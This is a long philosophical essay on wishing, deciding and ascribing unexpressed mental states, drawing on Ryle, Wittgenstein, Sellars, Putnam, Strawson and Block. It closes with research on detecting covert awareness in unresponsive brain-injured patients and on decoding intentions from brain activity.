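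Trying is a sign of wanting but does not define it. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a thirsty man who knows there is a drink in the fridge but stays on the couch, probably because another desire is stronger. It would be too harsh to say that he merely wishes he had a drink, since he would get up if the other desire went away. Someone who wishes that Troy had not fallen has no other desire holding her back, and nothing she could do would count as trying to get what she wishes for.

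The same person can have both attitudes to nearly the same thing. Drucker discusses Friedman's example of a box with unknown contents, where anyone who finds out what is inside will die. A woman who wonders what is in the box may say that she wants to know, or that she doesn't want to know, and both seem true. Drucker suggests that she may only wish she knew. By Anscombe's test this is a good description, since she will never lift the lid. But if someone invented a safe way to look inside and she ran to try it, we would say that she had wanted to know all along.

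### Does a wish need an act of predication?

Some philosophers hold that every thought with a content, and so every wish, involves an act. Peter Hanks and Scott Soames think that a proposition is a type of act, the act of *predicating* a property of an object. To think that a parrot called Rodrigo is red, a person has to pick out Rodrigo and represent him as red, and doing this gives her thought its content. Hanks thinks that predicating commits her to the claim and so is a form of judging. Soames thinks that predicating is neutral, and that judging, wondering and desiring are different ways of doing it, just as walking and crawling are different ways of getting from one place to another.

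*Acts of Desire* argues that this can't be right about desires. Schiller's main example is a man who can't fall asleep because he is cold. The man notices that the window is open, gets up and closes it. He clearly wanted the window closed, because he acted on that desire. He had in mind that the window was open and that he was cold, but Schiller sees no reason to suppose that he also thought of the window as closed. The man's discomfort and his belief about what caused it were enough to produce the desire. People often do picture what they want, but Schiller thinks they usually do so because they already want it.

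Another of his examples is a man at a bus stop on a snowy day who is looking forward to his friend's vegan crab cakes. We could say that he wants his friend to serve them, that he wants to have them for lunch, or that he wants to taste one. These are different propositions, and none seems to describe his desire best. It is hard to believe that the man performs a separate act of predication for each.

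A defender can reply that predication may be unconscious, as Soames allows. Schiller answers that the cold and the belief would still make the man go to the window without the unconscious act. A defender should not accept this, because once he gets to the window, the man has to know what to do with it and when to stop. If he is guiding his movements, as people do in Peacocke's account of intentional action, he needs some idea of the window as closed. Perhaps he had no such idea when he first felt cold, but then it is doubtful that he already wanted the window closed, rather than just wanting to stop being cold. Schiller thinks the man need not represent himself as warm either, so a defender still has to explain what gives this simpler desire its content.

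The crab cakes are less of a problem. The man is imagining their crisp texture and the tartar sauce, so he represents them as having certain properties. A defender could say that the various reports of his desire are rough descriptions of this one rich thought. Schiller doubts that people's reports of their own attitudes are so loose, but loose reports seem natural when someone is hungry.

Schiller discusses desiring, wanting and hoping, not wishing, and his objection is weaker when we extend it to wishes. The cold man's discomfort could lead him to the window without any thought of how things might be instead, but no discomfort could lead a person to a different yesterday. Price held that to wish that yesterday had been happy, a person has to *entertain* the proposition that it was, that is, have it in mind without necessarily believing it. He thought that wondering, desiring and believing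 something on an occasion all include entertaining a proposition. This seems right about wishing, at least. If someone felt miserable about yesterday without any thought of how it might have gone better, we would say that she was gloomy, not that she wished anything.

It applies only to occurrent wishes. Defenders of the act theory treat standing ones as dispositions.

Even if Hanks and Soames are right, they haven't shown that wishing is something people do in the way that counting or making a wish over a cake is. Stephen Schiffer, whom Schiller quotes, observed that the acts in Soames's theory need not be intentional or conscious. They are acts only in the wide sense of things that occur. The man in the meeting may predicate being Friday of the present day without performing any action.

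### The door and the bench again

If someone had asked the woman on the bench what she was doing, she could truthfully have answered, "Wondering whether I locked the door." As Deigan's comparison with craving shows, this doesn't settle whether she was active. As with her judgment, that depends on whether she went back over her morning. If she did, she was considering the question, and she could have stopped or tried remembering the sound of the lock instead. Otherwise the question only crossed her mind. Her story makes sense either way, because a passing thought is enough to prompt a judgment. It doesn't involve long-standing curiosity, since she had presumably not thought until then about whether she locked the door that morning.

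Her wish allows less choice. She wished that she had locked the door, which is different from making a wish, as the girl did with her candles, or wishing someone luck. She did not wish this on purpose or for a reason, though she could have dwelt on it afterwards if the phone had not rung. Her decision to go home was a sign that she wanted the door locked from then on, but not that she wished she had locked it earlier, because a woman who didn't mind having forgotten, and cared only about keeping burglars out that afternoon, would have made the same decision.

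## Ascribing a mental state when nothing is said or done

The woman on the bench told nobody about her wish, and by the time she could have acted on her decision to go home, she had no reason to. So far it has seemed obvious that she still wished and decided. Someone who doubts this may be asking any of three questions. The first, about existence, is whether a person can wish or decide something without giving any outward sign of it. The second, about evidence, is whether anyone else could ever have a reason to say that the woman did. The third, about meaning, is whether words such as "wish" and "decide" could mean anything if wishes and decisions never showed in anyone.

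These questions can have different answers. There are surely pebbles on the ocean floor that nobody will ever have a reason to mention. People probably wouldn't have the word "pebble" if every pebble had always been out of sight, but it doesn't follow that someone has seen each one. Putnam (1965) made a similar point about pain in *Brains and Behavior*. Suppose we explain "pain" as the feeling people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". We could not have explained the word this way if nobody had ever winced or said "ouch", but people could still have been in pain.

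### Outward criteria

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria. A criterion is, roughly, something that counts as evidence because of what a word means. Groaning and holding one's jaw are criteria for toothache, and someone who didn't know they were signs of it would not have understood the word "toothache". A red patch on the gum may also be evidence of toothache, but people had to discover this by experience.

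If Wittgenstein meant that every inner process must show itself, the woman's wish looks like a counterexample. He is easier to defend if we read him as answering the question about meaning. A father can teach his daughter the word "wish" when she stares at a bicycle in a shop window and sighs at the price. Without such occasions, nobody could teach the word or correct anyone who misused it. But once people have the word, they can apply it to a wish that doesn't show.

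Wittgenstein also attacked the idea that thinking is a process that runs alongside speech and gives it meaning. Brandt, in *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking*, explains one of his arguments against the view that "red" would be mere noise unless the speaker also had a mental image of red. Wittgenstein suggested replacing the image with a colour chart that the speaker carries around and consults. The chart doesn't explain how "red" gets its meaning, because people can use a chart in various ways too. If the chart needs a further process to give it a meaning, so does that process, and so on without end. Wittgenstein concluded that speech differs from a parrot's squawking in how and in what circumstances people use the words.

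This is a good argument about what gives words their meaning, but it doesn't imply that nothing happens in someone who thinks silently. Wittgenstein thought we could imagine people who think only out loud. One of them, in the woman's place on the bench, would have muttered about her door. The woman was silent, and we still need to say what happened instead.

### Thoughts that people keep to themselves

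Ryle answered in *The Concept of Mind* that silent speech is speech we withhold. A boy has to learn to talk aloud before he can talk silently to himself, and to read aloud before he can read under his breath. Ryle added that nobody read silently until the Middle Ages, which is doubtful, since Augustine described Ambrose doing so in the fourth century. Ryle therefore thought that we need a special skill to keep our thoughts to ourselves, but not to make them public. The secrecy is only a practical matter. A deaf man who uses sign language might hide his thoughts by signing behind his back, but if someone saw his hands, nobody would say that he had not been thinking.

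When people talk to themselves silently, Ryle thought, they deliberately hold back the words that would be due if they were speaking aloud. On his view, silent talk is "a flow of pregnant non-sayings", and nobody can overhear it because there is nothing to hear, not even faint sounds in a place where others can't listen.

But the woman on the next bench, who was thinking about lunch, also did not say "I left my door unlocked", and both women left many other things unsaid. Ryle observed that to refrain from saying something, a person must know what she would have said, but this doesn't distinguish the women, since both knew how to say the sentence. More promisingly, he wrote that someone who imagines humming a tune prepares for the notes that would come next. The first woman could have been preparing to say something about her door. But preparing happens at a particular time, and it went differently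 in the two women, so Ryle's account still needs an inner occurrence, even if it isn't a ghostly sound.

Sellars also began with speech, but he accepted inner episodes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* retells his story of a community whose members speak much as we do and have begun to construct scientific theories, but have no words for thoughts, wants or sensations. One of them, for example, might be replacing a kitchen tap. He reads some of the instructions aloud, announces what he will do next, and then falls silent but goes on working just as intelligently. To explain what happens during such silences, a man called Jones proposes that there are inner episodes that resemble speech but make no sound, and that these produce the intelligent behaviour whether or not the person talks. He calls them thoughts. At first they are theoretical posits, like the unobservable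 particles of physics, but the others eventually learn to report their own thoughts without inferring them.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, defends this account with a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. Thoughts come before speech in the order of being, because a thought causes the remark that expresses it, but speech comes first in the order of knowing, because we come to understand what thoughts are by comparing them with remarks. Rosenthal argues that John Searle confuses the two orders when he claims that we must explain what speech is in terms of thought because speech depends on thought for its meaning. A more common objection to Sellars is that everyone knows what thinking is just by doing it consciously. Rosenthal replies that people need concepts to recognise a thought as a thought, and that nobody has explained how consciousness could supply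 those concepts.

Sellars's story shows how people could have a word for something that is often hidden, though not that anyone learned the word "thought" this way. It also separates the three questions. The word gets its meaning from the comparison with speech, Jones's evidence for thoughts is that they explain what people do, and a particular thought can occur without explaining anything he can see. Jones would have had no reason to say that the woman on the bench was thinking about her door, but his theory allows for such a thought, just as physics allows for particles that pass through a detector without setting it off.

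Sellars also told a simpler story about a child who at first thinks only out loud and then learns to keep its thoughts to itself. On this account, which he considered an oversimplification, to think silently that it is raining is to be on the point of saying so. This supplies what Ryle's non-sayings lacked, since for a moment the first woman was on the point of saying something about her door, and her neighbour something about soup. The account works less well for the person who suddenly realises, without putting it into words, that she has left her keys behind.

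### Interpreting conduct as a whole

Geach raised a difficulty for anyone who tries to match each mental state with its own outward signs. He argued that the behaviour that goes with a belief depends on what the person wants. Samuel Johnson once stood bareheaded in the rain in Uttoxeter market as a penance for having disobeyed his father. Geach pointed out that if Johnson had stood there waiting for a shower to start, nobody could have told from his behaviour that he expected rain unless they knew he wanted to do penance.

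Desires depend on beliefs in the same way. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits the argument to Roderick Chisholm as well as Geach, and illustrates it with a man who wants an ice cream cone. If someone holds one out to him, he will take it only if he knows what it is and doesn't suspect it contains axle grease. Even then he may refuse because he doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. So we can't say what someone with a certain desire will do without mentioning their other mental states.

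Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett responded by tying ascription to a person's conduct as a whole. Davidson held that an interpreter has to work out what someone believes, wants and means all together, and can do so only by assuming that the person is largely consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. When we take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and in detail, really has beliefs. Philosophers call such views *interpretationism*.

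An interpretationist can still ascribe beliefs to the woman during an hour of silence. She has used her front door for years, and any sensible interpretation of her life would include the belief that she has one. Her passing wish is harder to ascribe. Someone who knew everything she ever said and did could suppose either that she wished she had locked her door or that she was thinking about lunch, and would predict the same conduct either way. If only conduct counts, there is no fact about which of these happened. Davidson and Dennett both accepted that more than one interpretation may sometimes be equally good, but this is hard to accept here, because the woman herself knew what she wished. They could add that conduct includes what she would have said if asked. This picks out the right interpretation, but it is open to Geach's complaint about Ryle, that his account turns an actual difference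 between two people into a merely hypothetical one.

### People who never show pain

Putnam was arguing against *logical behaviourism*, originally the view that we can translate all talk about mental events into talk about actual and possible behaviour. By the 1960s its supporters had mostly retreated to the claim that some statements about behaviour follow from statements about the mind because of what the words mean, even if the statements about behaviour must be qualified with "normally" or "probably".

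Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who think it important never to show pain. The adults don't wince, scream, sob or sweat. They will admit to being in agony, but only in pleasant, even voices, and they say that this takes great willpower. A behaviourist might reply that we may say that members of the species feel pain because their children cry. So Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born able to talk and sharing the adults' ideals.

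Then one adult adopts our customs and begins to wince, though he reports that his pains are no worse than before. It seems absurd to say, as the behaviourist would have to, that this one adult has made it proper to ascribe pain to the whole species, and that doing so would have been improper if he had never lived.

The "super-super-spartans" won't even talk about pain, and they pretend not to know the word. One of them may think to himself that the pain is unbearable, that he will scream if it lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concluded that if this story is consistent, nothing about behaviour follows from the statement alone that someone is in pain.

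He supported this by comparing pain with a disease. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. After the virus was discovered, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio, and they could also have found the disease in people with no symptoms. They had not changed the meaning of "polio", which had always named whatever disease normally caused those symptoms. Pain likewise normally causes winces and groans, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

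Putnam also explained how outsiders could find out about the hidden pain. They might examine the super-super-spartans' brains for an electrical pattern that accompanies pain in other people. That would not be enough, since the pattern might have a different cause in super-super-spartans. But suppose that human brains gave off waves that a simple code turned into English sentences, and that these sentences matched what people said they were thinking. If the same code turned a super-super-spartan's waves into coherent complaints about agony, chance could not explain the result. Putnam compared this with the evidence that there is cadmium in the sun. Scientists can trust cadmium's characteristic lines in sunlight as evidence without first heating cadmium on the sun.

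He accepted that such evidence could mislead. Scientists might later discover another kind of wave that decoded as gloating over the success of the trick with the first kind. But without any sign of it, such a far-fetched possibility is no reason to reject the simplest explanation. Researchers who look for awareness in patients who cannot respond must also rely on correlations that they first established in other people.

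The example refutes logical behaviourism, but a dispositionalist can reply that the man who is about to scream is disposed to scream and his training stops him, just as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. He is also disposed to think about his pain and to dislike it. Ryle's dispositions include readiness to think and feel as well as to act, and Putnam did not describe anyone who has none of these dispositions.

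The example also doesn't refute Wittgenstein, if his claim was about meaning. The super-super-spartans have their own word for pain only because Putnam supposed that they might be born with it, and he did not explain how they could have learned it from one another. He described them using our word "pain", which we learned among people who wince. He agreed that pain's usual effects make it possible for us to talk about it as we do. So the super-super-spartans can be in pain, and outsiders could find this out, but the example doesn't show that "pain" could have had its meaning if nobody had ever expressed pain.

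### The Weather Watchers

The super-super-spartans could scream if they chose to, but the Weather Watchers that Galen Strawson described in *Mental Reality* (1994) could not. They are rooted to the ground and passionately interested in the weather. They think about it, hope for sunshine and have feelings about what comes. But their bodies can't move or make a sound, and they are not even disposed to act.

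In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley reads the story as mainly an attempt to refute the view that to want something is to be disposed to act, and he thinks it succeeds. An obvious reply is that the Watchers would act if they could. Someone with a paralysed body still has dispositions to act, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating, and perhaps the Watchers have them too.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson's answer that something isn't disposed to act merely because it would act if it were turned into an agent. A heap of the chemicals that make up a human body would applaud an opera if someone first assembled it into a concertgoer, but the heap has no disposition to applaud. The Watchers would likewise need new bodies before they could do anything about the weather, whereas a paralysed person is already an agent.

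Milligan wants a stricter rule, because people also have desires that they can do nothing about. On this rule, we can't say that someone is disposed to act merely because she would act if she changed her mind about what is desirable or about what would bring it about. Without the part about what is desirable, we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit murder, since he would have done so if he had come to think it desirable.

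The second part is less convincing. A lost hiker who wants to get home will take the left-hand path if she comes to believe that it leads there. Milligan has to say that until then she is disposed only to acquire a disposition to take it. According to Milligan, Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, regarded this sort of distinction as a quibble. It seems to be one in the hiker's case, because she is already ready to do whatever she thinks will get her home. If someone who wishes that yesterday had been happier is ready to act in the same sense, we learn almost nothing from her readiness, because she cannot discover a way to make yesterday happier.

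Milligan also answers the suspicion that such desires aren't real. He imagines a man whose best friend has written a paper claiming that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man doesn't care about the substance, but he cares about his friend, so he sincerely wants it to be water. He can do nothing to make it so, and this doesn't frustrate him. His desire has what Milligan calls a "borrowed seriousness", and it seems wrong to call it a pretence.

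A dispositionalist can still say that the man would be pleased to learn that his friend was right, and that a Watcher who wants rain is disposed to be pleased when it rains. The story counts only against the narrower view that every desire is a disposition to behave. Strawson might welcome this reply, because he thought that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action.

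Interpretationists face a harder problem, since there is no conduct to interpret. Dennett could refuse to accept that the Watchers have any thoughts, and ask what makes one of their inner states a hope for rain rather than a fear of it. Strawson says that it is a hope but doesn't explain what makes it one. Perhaps it is a hope because a Watcher who has it feels glad when rain comes, though Dennett could ask the same question about gladness. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, but the lack of one doesn't show that the story is impossible.

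It would also be much harder to find out what a Watcher thinks than what a super-super-spartan thinks. Putnam's scientists could check their code against what ordinary people said, and then apply it to brains of the same kind. But no Watcher has ever said anything, so even if scientists found that a certain inner state occurs whenever clouds gather, they would still have to work out whether it was a hope, a fear or just a reaction to the dark.

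### A machine that answers from a list

Silence is one obstacle to ascribing mental states, and the other is that something may talk and act as if it had thoughts when it has none. According to Block, the usual arguments against behaviourism don't cover this second case. The super-spartans show that behaviour isn't necessary for pain, and someone who fakes pain perfectly shows that it isn't sufficient. But it is hard to imagine someone who fakes intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to think or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

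A behaviourist could therefore define intelligence as the capacity, rather than the disposition, to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. A paralysed woman or a man pretending to be stupid may not be disposed to reply sensibly, but both have the capacity to. Replacing dispositions with capacities would not help to define pain, since super-spartans who feel fine have the same capacity to scream as those in agony.

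Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it looks for the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It may produce a brilliant pun, but only because a programmer thought of it. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

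Block compared his machine with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The man appears to be a genius until someone notices the trick, and then his moves are no longer evidence that he can play well. We can conclude this without a theory of what goes on in good players, just as Block didn't need a full account of intelligence to say that his machine lacks it.

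Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that the person typing sends only thirty messages in the hour, each chosen from a thousand sentences. Even if the programmers store just one reply to each message, they will need about 10<sup>90</sup> conversations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. An interpretationist can therefore say that anything we ever meet that talks so well must work in some other way. That seems right, and it makes conversation good evidence in practice. But an interpretationist who says this concedes that how a thing works matters, since the evidence can be trusted because the list is impossible to build.

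*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. This argument requires the machine's conversation to differ from a person's, and the obvious differences are not enough. For example, the machine can't discuss this morning's news, but Block points out that neither could Robinson Crusoe.

Block agrees that it would be chauvinistic to deny intelligence to Martians who traded with us and enjoyed our films but processed information very differently. This should answer philosophers who may suspect him of prejudice against minds unlike ours. His argument denies intelligence only to things that work the way the machine does, so it leaves open whether other things that talk, such as language models, are intelligent.

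### Different verbs, different evidence

Even for ordinary people, what counts as evidence of a mental state depends on the verb. Ryle noted that "remember" has two different uses. To say that a woman remembers the Greek alphabet is to say that she learned it and hasn't forgotten it, which may be true while she is asleep. To say that a witness remembered a collision while a barrister questioned him is to report an occurrence, which may have taken effort or caused him distress. If the woman doesn't recite the alphabet for an hour, that doesn't suggest she has forgotten it. But to say that the witness recalled the collision during a particular hour, we need evidence that he did so then. For example, he may say so afterwards, or suddenly ask for a pen and draw the positions of the cars.

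The same difference separates "judge" and "decide" from "believe" and "intend". Suppose that on Monday a man had no intention of leaving his job, and on Wednesday he was planning his farewell party. That is good evidence that he had come to intend to leave, but weaker evidence that he decided to, since people often come to intend something without any act of deciding. If he was torn on Monday night and said on Tuesday morning that he had made up his mind, we have a reason to say that he decided, and some idea of when.

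If someone says and does nothing for an hour to show a standing belief or intention, that is usually poor evidence that they lack it, but in some circumstances it is good evidence. If a man sits reading in a cinema foyer while smoke pours in, we have an excellent reason to think he doesn't believe the building is on fire, provided that he wants to live and knows where the exit is. If he had meant to leave at three and is still there at four with nothing to stop him, he has probably changed his mind. Geach's point is relevant both when a belief doesn't show and when it should, because we can use what a person wants to explain the first and predict the second.

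Someone with an idle wish may never face a situation in which he would act on it. A man might, for example, have wished since middle age that he had learned the piano as a child. He might linger when he hears someone practising, or say "if only" after a few drinks, but he could easily do neither, whereas the super-spartans need effort to hide their pain. If he never shows any sign of the wish, his wife has no reason to say that he has it and hardly any reason to say that he doesn't.

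The wish of the woman on the bench was even harder to detect, because it lasted only a few moments. Anyone who ascribed it to her would have needed evidence that it occurred in those moments, and an idle wish leaves little. Her own word would have been almost the only evidence.

Wishing isn't a performance, but that doesn't show that someone who reports a wish has nothing inner to report. A headache isn't a performance either, and we still count it as inner. Ryle came close to making this mistake about hearing. He observed that a man's neighbour at a concert may see him beating time, but doesn't see him hear the music. Ryle added that the neighbour doesn't fail to see it either, since hearing is not a doing, and so it is neither a public doing nor a secret one. Perhaps hearing isn't a doing. But if a deaf man in the next row is beating time by watching the conductor, something is going on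 in the man who hears the music that isn't going on in the deaf man.

Ryle's reasoning does work for skills. When a clown trips and tumbles on purpose, the audience admires his skill, and Ryle denied that this skill is a second, hidden performance inside the clown's head. He was right because a skill is a disposition and not an occurrence of any kind. The woman's wish, like her judgment, was an occurrence, whether or not she performed it.

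Another mistake is to think that a lack of behaviour can prove by itself that someone lacks a mental state. Missing behaviour may be strong evidence that someone doesn't believe something, as in the cinema, or almost no evidence, as with the man who wishes he had learned the piano. People who treat it as proof may be relying on the more plausible claim that we could not have words for mental states if none of them ever showed in behaviour.

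We shouldn't ascribe thoughts to something merely because it could have them without showing it. Pebbles are as motionless as Strawson's Weather Watchers, but that gives us no reason to suppose that pebbles hope for rain. The Watchers have hopes because Strawson stipulates that they do. To ascribe hopes to a real creature that never moved or made a sound, we would need some other reason, such as finding that its brain worked like that of a creature whose hopes we already knew about.

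## Evidence from brain recordings of people who give no outward sign

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and seem awake but don't respond to anything anyone says. Doctors call this a *vegetative state*, or unresponsive wakefulness. Like the scientists in Putnam's story, researchers can look in these patients for brain activity that they first recorded in people who can say what they are thinking.

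In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a young woman in a vegetative state using functional MRI, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They told her to imagine playing tennis, imagine visiting the rooms of her home, or relax. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. Owen and colleagues concluded that she had decided to cooperate and was undoubtedly aware.

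Martin Monti and colleagues gave the same tasks to 54 patients in 2010. Five succeeded, according to *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), a study of expert opinion. Doctors had diagnosed two of the five as vegetative and three as *minimally conscious*, which means they showed signs of awareness, but inconsistently. One patient also answered yes-or-no questions about his own life by imagining a movement for one answer and a place for the other.

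### Why the method needs a performance

Unlike "believe", "imagine" passes the grammatical tests. A doctor can ask a patient to start imagining a game of tennis, to keep it up for half a minute and then to stop. *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury* describes a version of this task in which the patient starts at the words "imagine playing tennis" and continues until "now just relax", repeating the cycle for five and a half minutes. The researchers know in advance when brain activity should rise and fall if the patient is following the instructions, so they can compare the periods of imagining with the periods of rest.

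Comparing recordings made while a patient imagines tennis with recordings made while he rests would not detect a belief. Suppose he believes that he has a brother. He believes it during both recordings, so whatever makes it true that he believes it is the same in both. He also couldn't follow an instruction to believe it for half a minute and then stop, because nobody can believe something at will. But the researchers can ask him whether he has a brother. If he imagines tennis to say yes, they learn about his belief from his answer.

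A passing wish begins and ends, but people don't have one on request. The patient may briefly wish that the scanner were quieter, and something will happen in his brain when he does, but the researchers don't know when to look or what pattern to look for. They would again have to ask him. His reply would be an avowal, even though he neither spoke nor moved, and like any avowal it would be reliable only to the extent that he was sincere and understood the question.

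We can therefore use the method to learn about a patient's beliefs and wishes only if he can also do something, such as keep up a mental image. A patient who has many beliefs and wishes but can't concentrate well enough to do this would look the same as a patient who has none.

### Could the word "tennis" be enough?

Unconscious people's brains still respond to speech, so brain activity in a patient who has only heard speech is not good evidence of awareness. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who follow commands from those whose brains process language but who show no evidence of doing so consciously. Critics of the 2006 experiment suspected that Owen's patient belonged in the second group.

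Greenberg (2007), in a *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, pointed out that the instructions always ended with the thing to be imagined, so the last word might have set off the brain activity automatically. He suggested playing the patient a sentence that gave no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis", or asking her to imagine visiting the rooms in her home after playing tennis. If she understood the longer instruction, her brain activity should match imagining the rooms rather than imagining tennis.

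Nachev and Husain (2007) made a more general objection. Even if imagining tennis always produces a certain pattern of brain activity, the pattern proves that someone is imagining tennis only if nothing else can produce it. They proposed comparing responses to the instructions "imagine playing tennis" and "do not imagine playing tennis", which use nearly the same words.

Defenders of the method usually appeal to how long the activity lasts. An automatic reaction to a word should soon fade, whereas the patient's imagining has to continue until the instruction to relax. Nachev and Husain replied that duration can't settle the matter, because the scanner's signal is itself slow. This is a reasonable worry about activity that lasts a few seconds, but it doesn't explain activity that lasts half a minute, stops at "now just relax" and does the same in the next cycle. Some automatic processes do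 last, such as having a song stuck in your head, but it would be surprising if one stopped every time someone said "relax".

The yes-or-no answers are a better reply. A patient can be asked whether he has a brother without any mention of tennis or houses. If his brain activity matches the right answers to a series of such questions, he must be choosing what to imagine according to what he hears and what he knows about his family. An automatic reaction to a single word wouldn't produce that match. But this reply helps only with patients who can answer questions, and most who pass the simpler test have not shown that they can.

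Nachev and Husain also objected to the claim that the woman had decided to cooperate. They noted that if her scan had shown nothing, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, not that she had refused. Nachev and Husain seem right that the experiment gave no evidence of a decision. But people can act intentionally without deciding to, so the woman could still have imagined tennis on purpose.

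### One patient in four

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from far more people: 353 patients at six centres in several countries. Some had functional MRI, some had electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, and about a third had both. The tasks included imagining playing tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to open and close it.

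At the bedside, 241 of the patients did not respond to commands, but at least one of the recordings showed a response in 60 of them (25 per cent). Of these 60, 32 were minimally conscious and showed some outward sign of awareness, such as following something with their eyes. The other 28 were among the 140 patients whom the bedside examination classed as unconscious, a rate of one in five. *Can she hear me?* (2026), a discussion of what such patients may experience, applies the figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness, which is somewhat higher than these numbers suggest.

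The other 112 patients could follow commands at the bedside or speak intelligibly. Only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, responded on the recordings, so the tests missed most of the people known to be able to do what someone asked. Bodien and colleagues suggest that imagining something for minutes takes more memory and persistence than obeying a single command. They also set their tests to avoid false alarms, which made the tests more likely to miss real responses. A patient's failure to respond in the scanner is therefore very little reason to think that he isn't aware.

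The figure of 25 per cent isn't an estimate for all such patients. It ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patient. The two methods also agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Patients' alertness may have changed between tests, or the methods may detect different things. Among the patients without a bedside response who had both tests, 46 per cent responded on at least one, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only functional MRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG. A second test gives a patient another opportunity to respond, but it also makes a false positive more likely.

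In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) measured how common false alarms are. They took EEG recordings from 974 hospital patients to whom researchers had given no commands, and analysed them as if commands had come at particular times. Seven of ten published methods each wrongly found a response in at most 6.9 per cent of patients. The other three did so in 14 to 23 per cent, and the results were similar in 730 further patients. One of the three found a response in 14 per cent of patients after a single run, but in 63 per cent when a positive result on any of seven runs counted.

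These results don't show that the patients in the original studies were unaware. Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the methods from published descriptions, and when they rebuilt two of them a second time, the versions disagreed. But the results do affect how far we can trust the figure of one in four. Bodien and colleagues report that their centres had tried four of the ten methods on healthy people, and one of those four is among the three that produced too many false alarms. If every test had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, we would expect about 16 of the 241 patients to respond by chance, far fewer than 60. If many centres had used the faulty method, we would expect considerably more than 16. We can therefore be much more certain that some of these patients are aware than that a quarter of them are.

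Gorenshtein and colleagues also corrected the faulty method, which had treated measurements taken during the same command as independent. The false-alarm rate in new patients fell to 0.8 per cent. The corrected method still distinguished imagining a hand movement from resting in 93 per cent of sessions with stroke patients, but it distinguished imagining the left hand from imagining the right in only 4 per cent of another group. So it may show that a patient is engaged in some task without showing what he is imagining. This may not matter for detecting awareness, because someone who makes an effort each time he hears the instruction is still doing something on request, but it matters a great deal for answering questions, since his answer depends on which of two things he imagines.

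Whether a patient gives no outward sign also depends on who is looking. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) reports movements in response to commands that people at the bedside can miss. A better-placed observer could see whatever these patients are hiding, just as one could see the signs that Ryle's deaf man makes behind his back.

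### Intentions before the act

Other researchers have tried to detect what healthy people intend before they act on it. Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked eight people in a scanner to choose silently between adding and subtracting. About 3 to 11 seconds later, they saw two numbers, and then four possible answers. One was the sum, one was the difference and two were wrong, so each person's answer showed which operation she had chosen. The four answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

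The researchers trained a computer program, or *decoder*, on some of the recordings and tested it on others. It identified the right task 71 per cent of the time from the pattern of activity in one region at the front of the brain during the delay, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. The overall level of activity was the same for both tasks, and only the detailed pattern differed.

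It isn't obvious that this pattern was the intention. The participants had to stay ready, and some may have silently repeated "add" to themselves. Once the numbers appeared, the task could no longer be identified from activity in the same region, only from activity in a region further back. Yet people who are adding on purpose presumably still intend to add. Haynes told Live Science that the brain has to copy an intention from one region to another before a person can carry it out. But the first region might instead have been involved in keeping a plan ready, which people do for a few seconds, not for as long as they intend something. A woman who has intended since Tuesday to confront her brother on Sunday may not be keeping anything ready in this sense.

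*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), by Soon, Brass and colleagues, reports a search for signs of a decision before people were aware of making one. Twelve people had their brain activity recorded while they pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters changed on a screen every half second, and the participants reported which letter had been showing when they decided. They usually placed the decision within a second of the press. Yet seven seconds before the reported decision, activity in two regions already carried some information about which button they would press. Allowing for the slowness of the signal, that lead could be up to ten seconds.

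Soon and colleagues called the accuracy high, but their graphs for these regions run only from 50 to 60 per cent. A decoder with 60 per cent accuracy would predict about 60 out of 100 presses correctly, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. Consistently doing this well is good evidence that the activity is related to the choice, but it is poor evidence about any particular press, and it doesn't show that the person had already decided. Someone who knows that a friend orders tea slightly more often than coffee can also predict the friend's order better than chance, before the friend has thought about it.

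Low accuracy could mean that the person has already decided and the scanner detects the decision poorly, or that the person is only leaning one way and the scanner detects that well. On the accumulator model, in which activity for one option has to reach a threshold, activity might favour the left button for several seconds and the person might still press the right one. The press release on idw, a German science news service, was more cautious than many of the headlines. The researchers said they didn't know where the final decision was made, or whether people could still reverse a decision that these regions had prepared.

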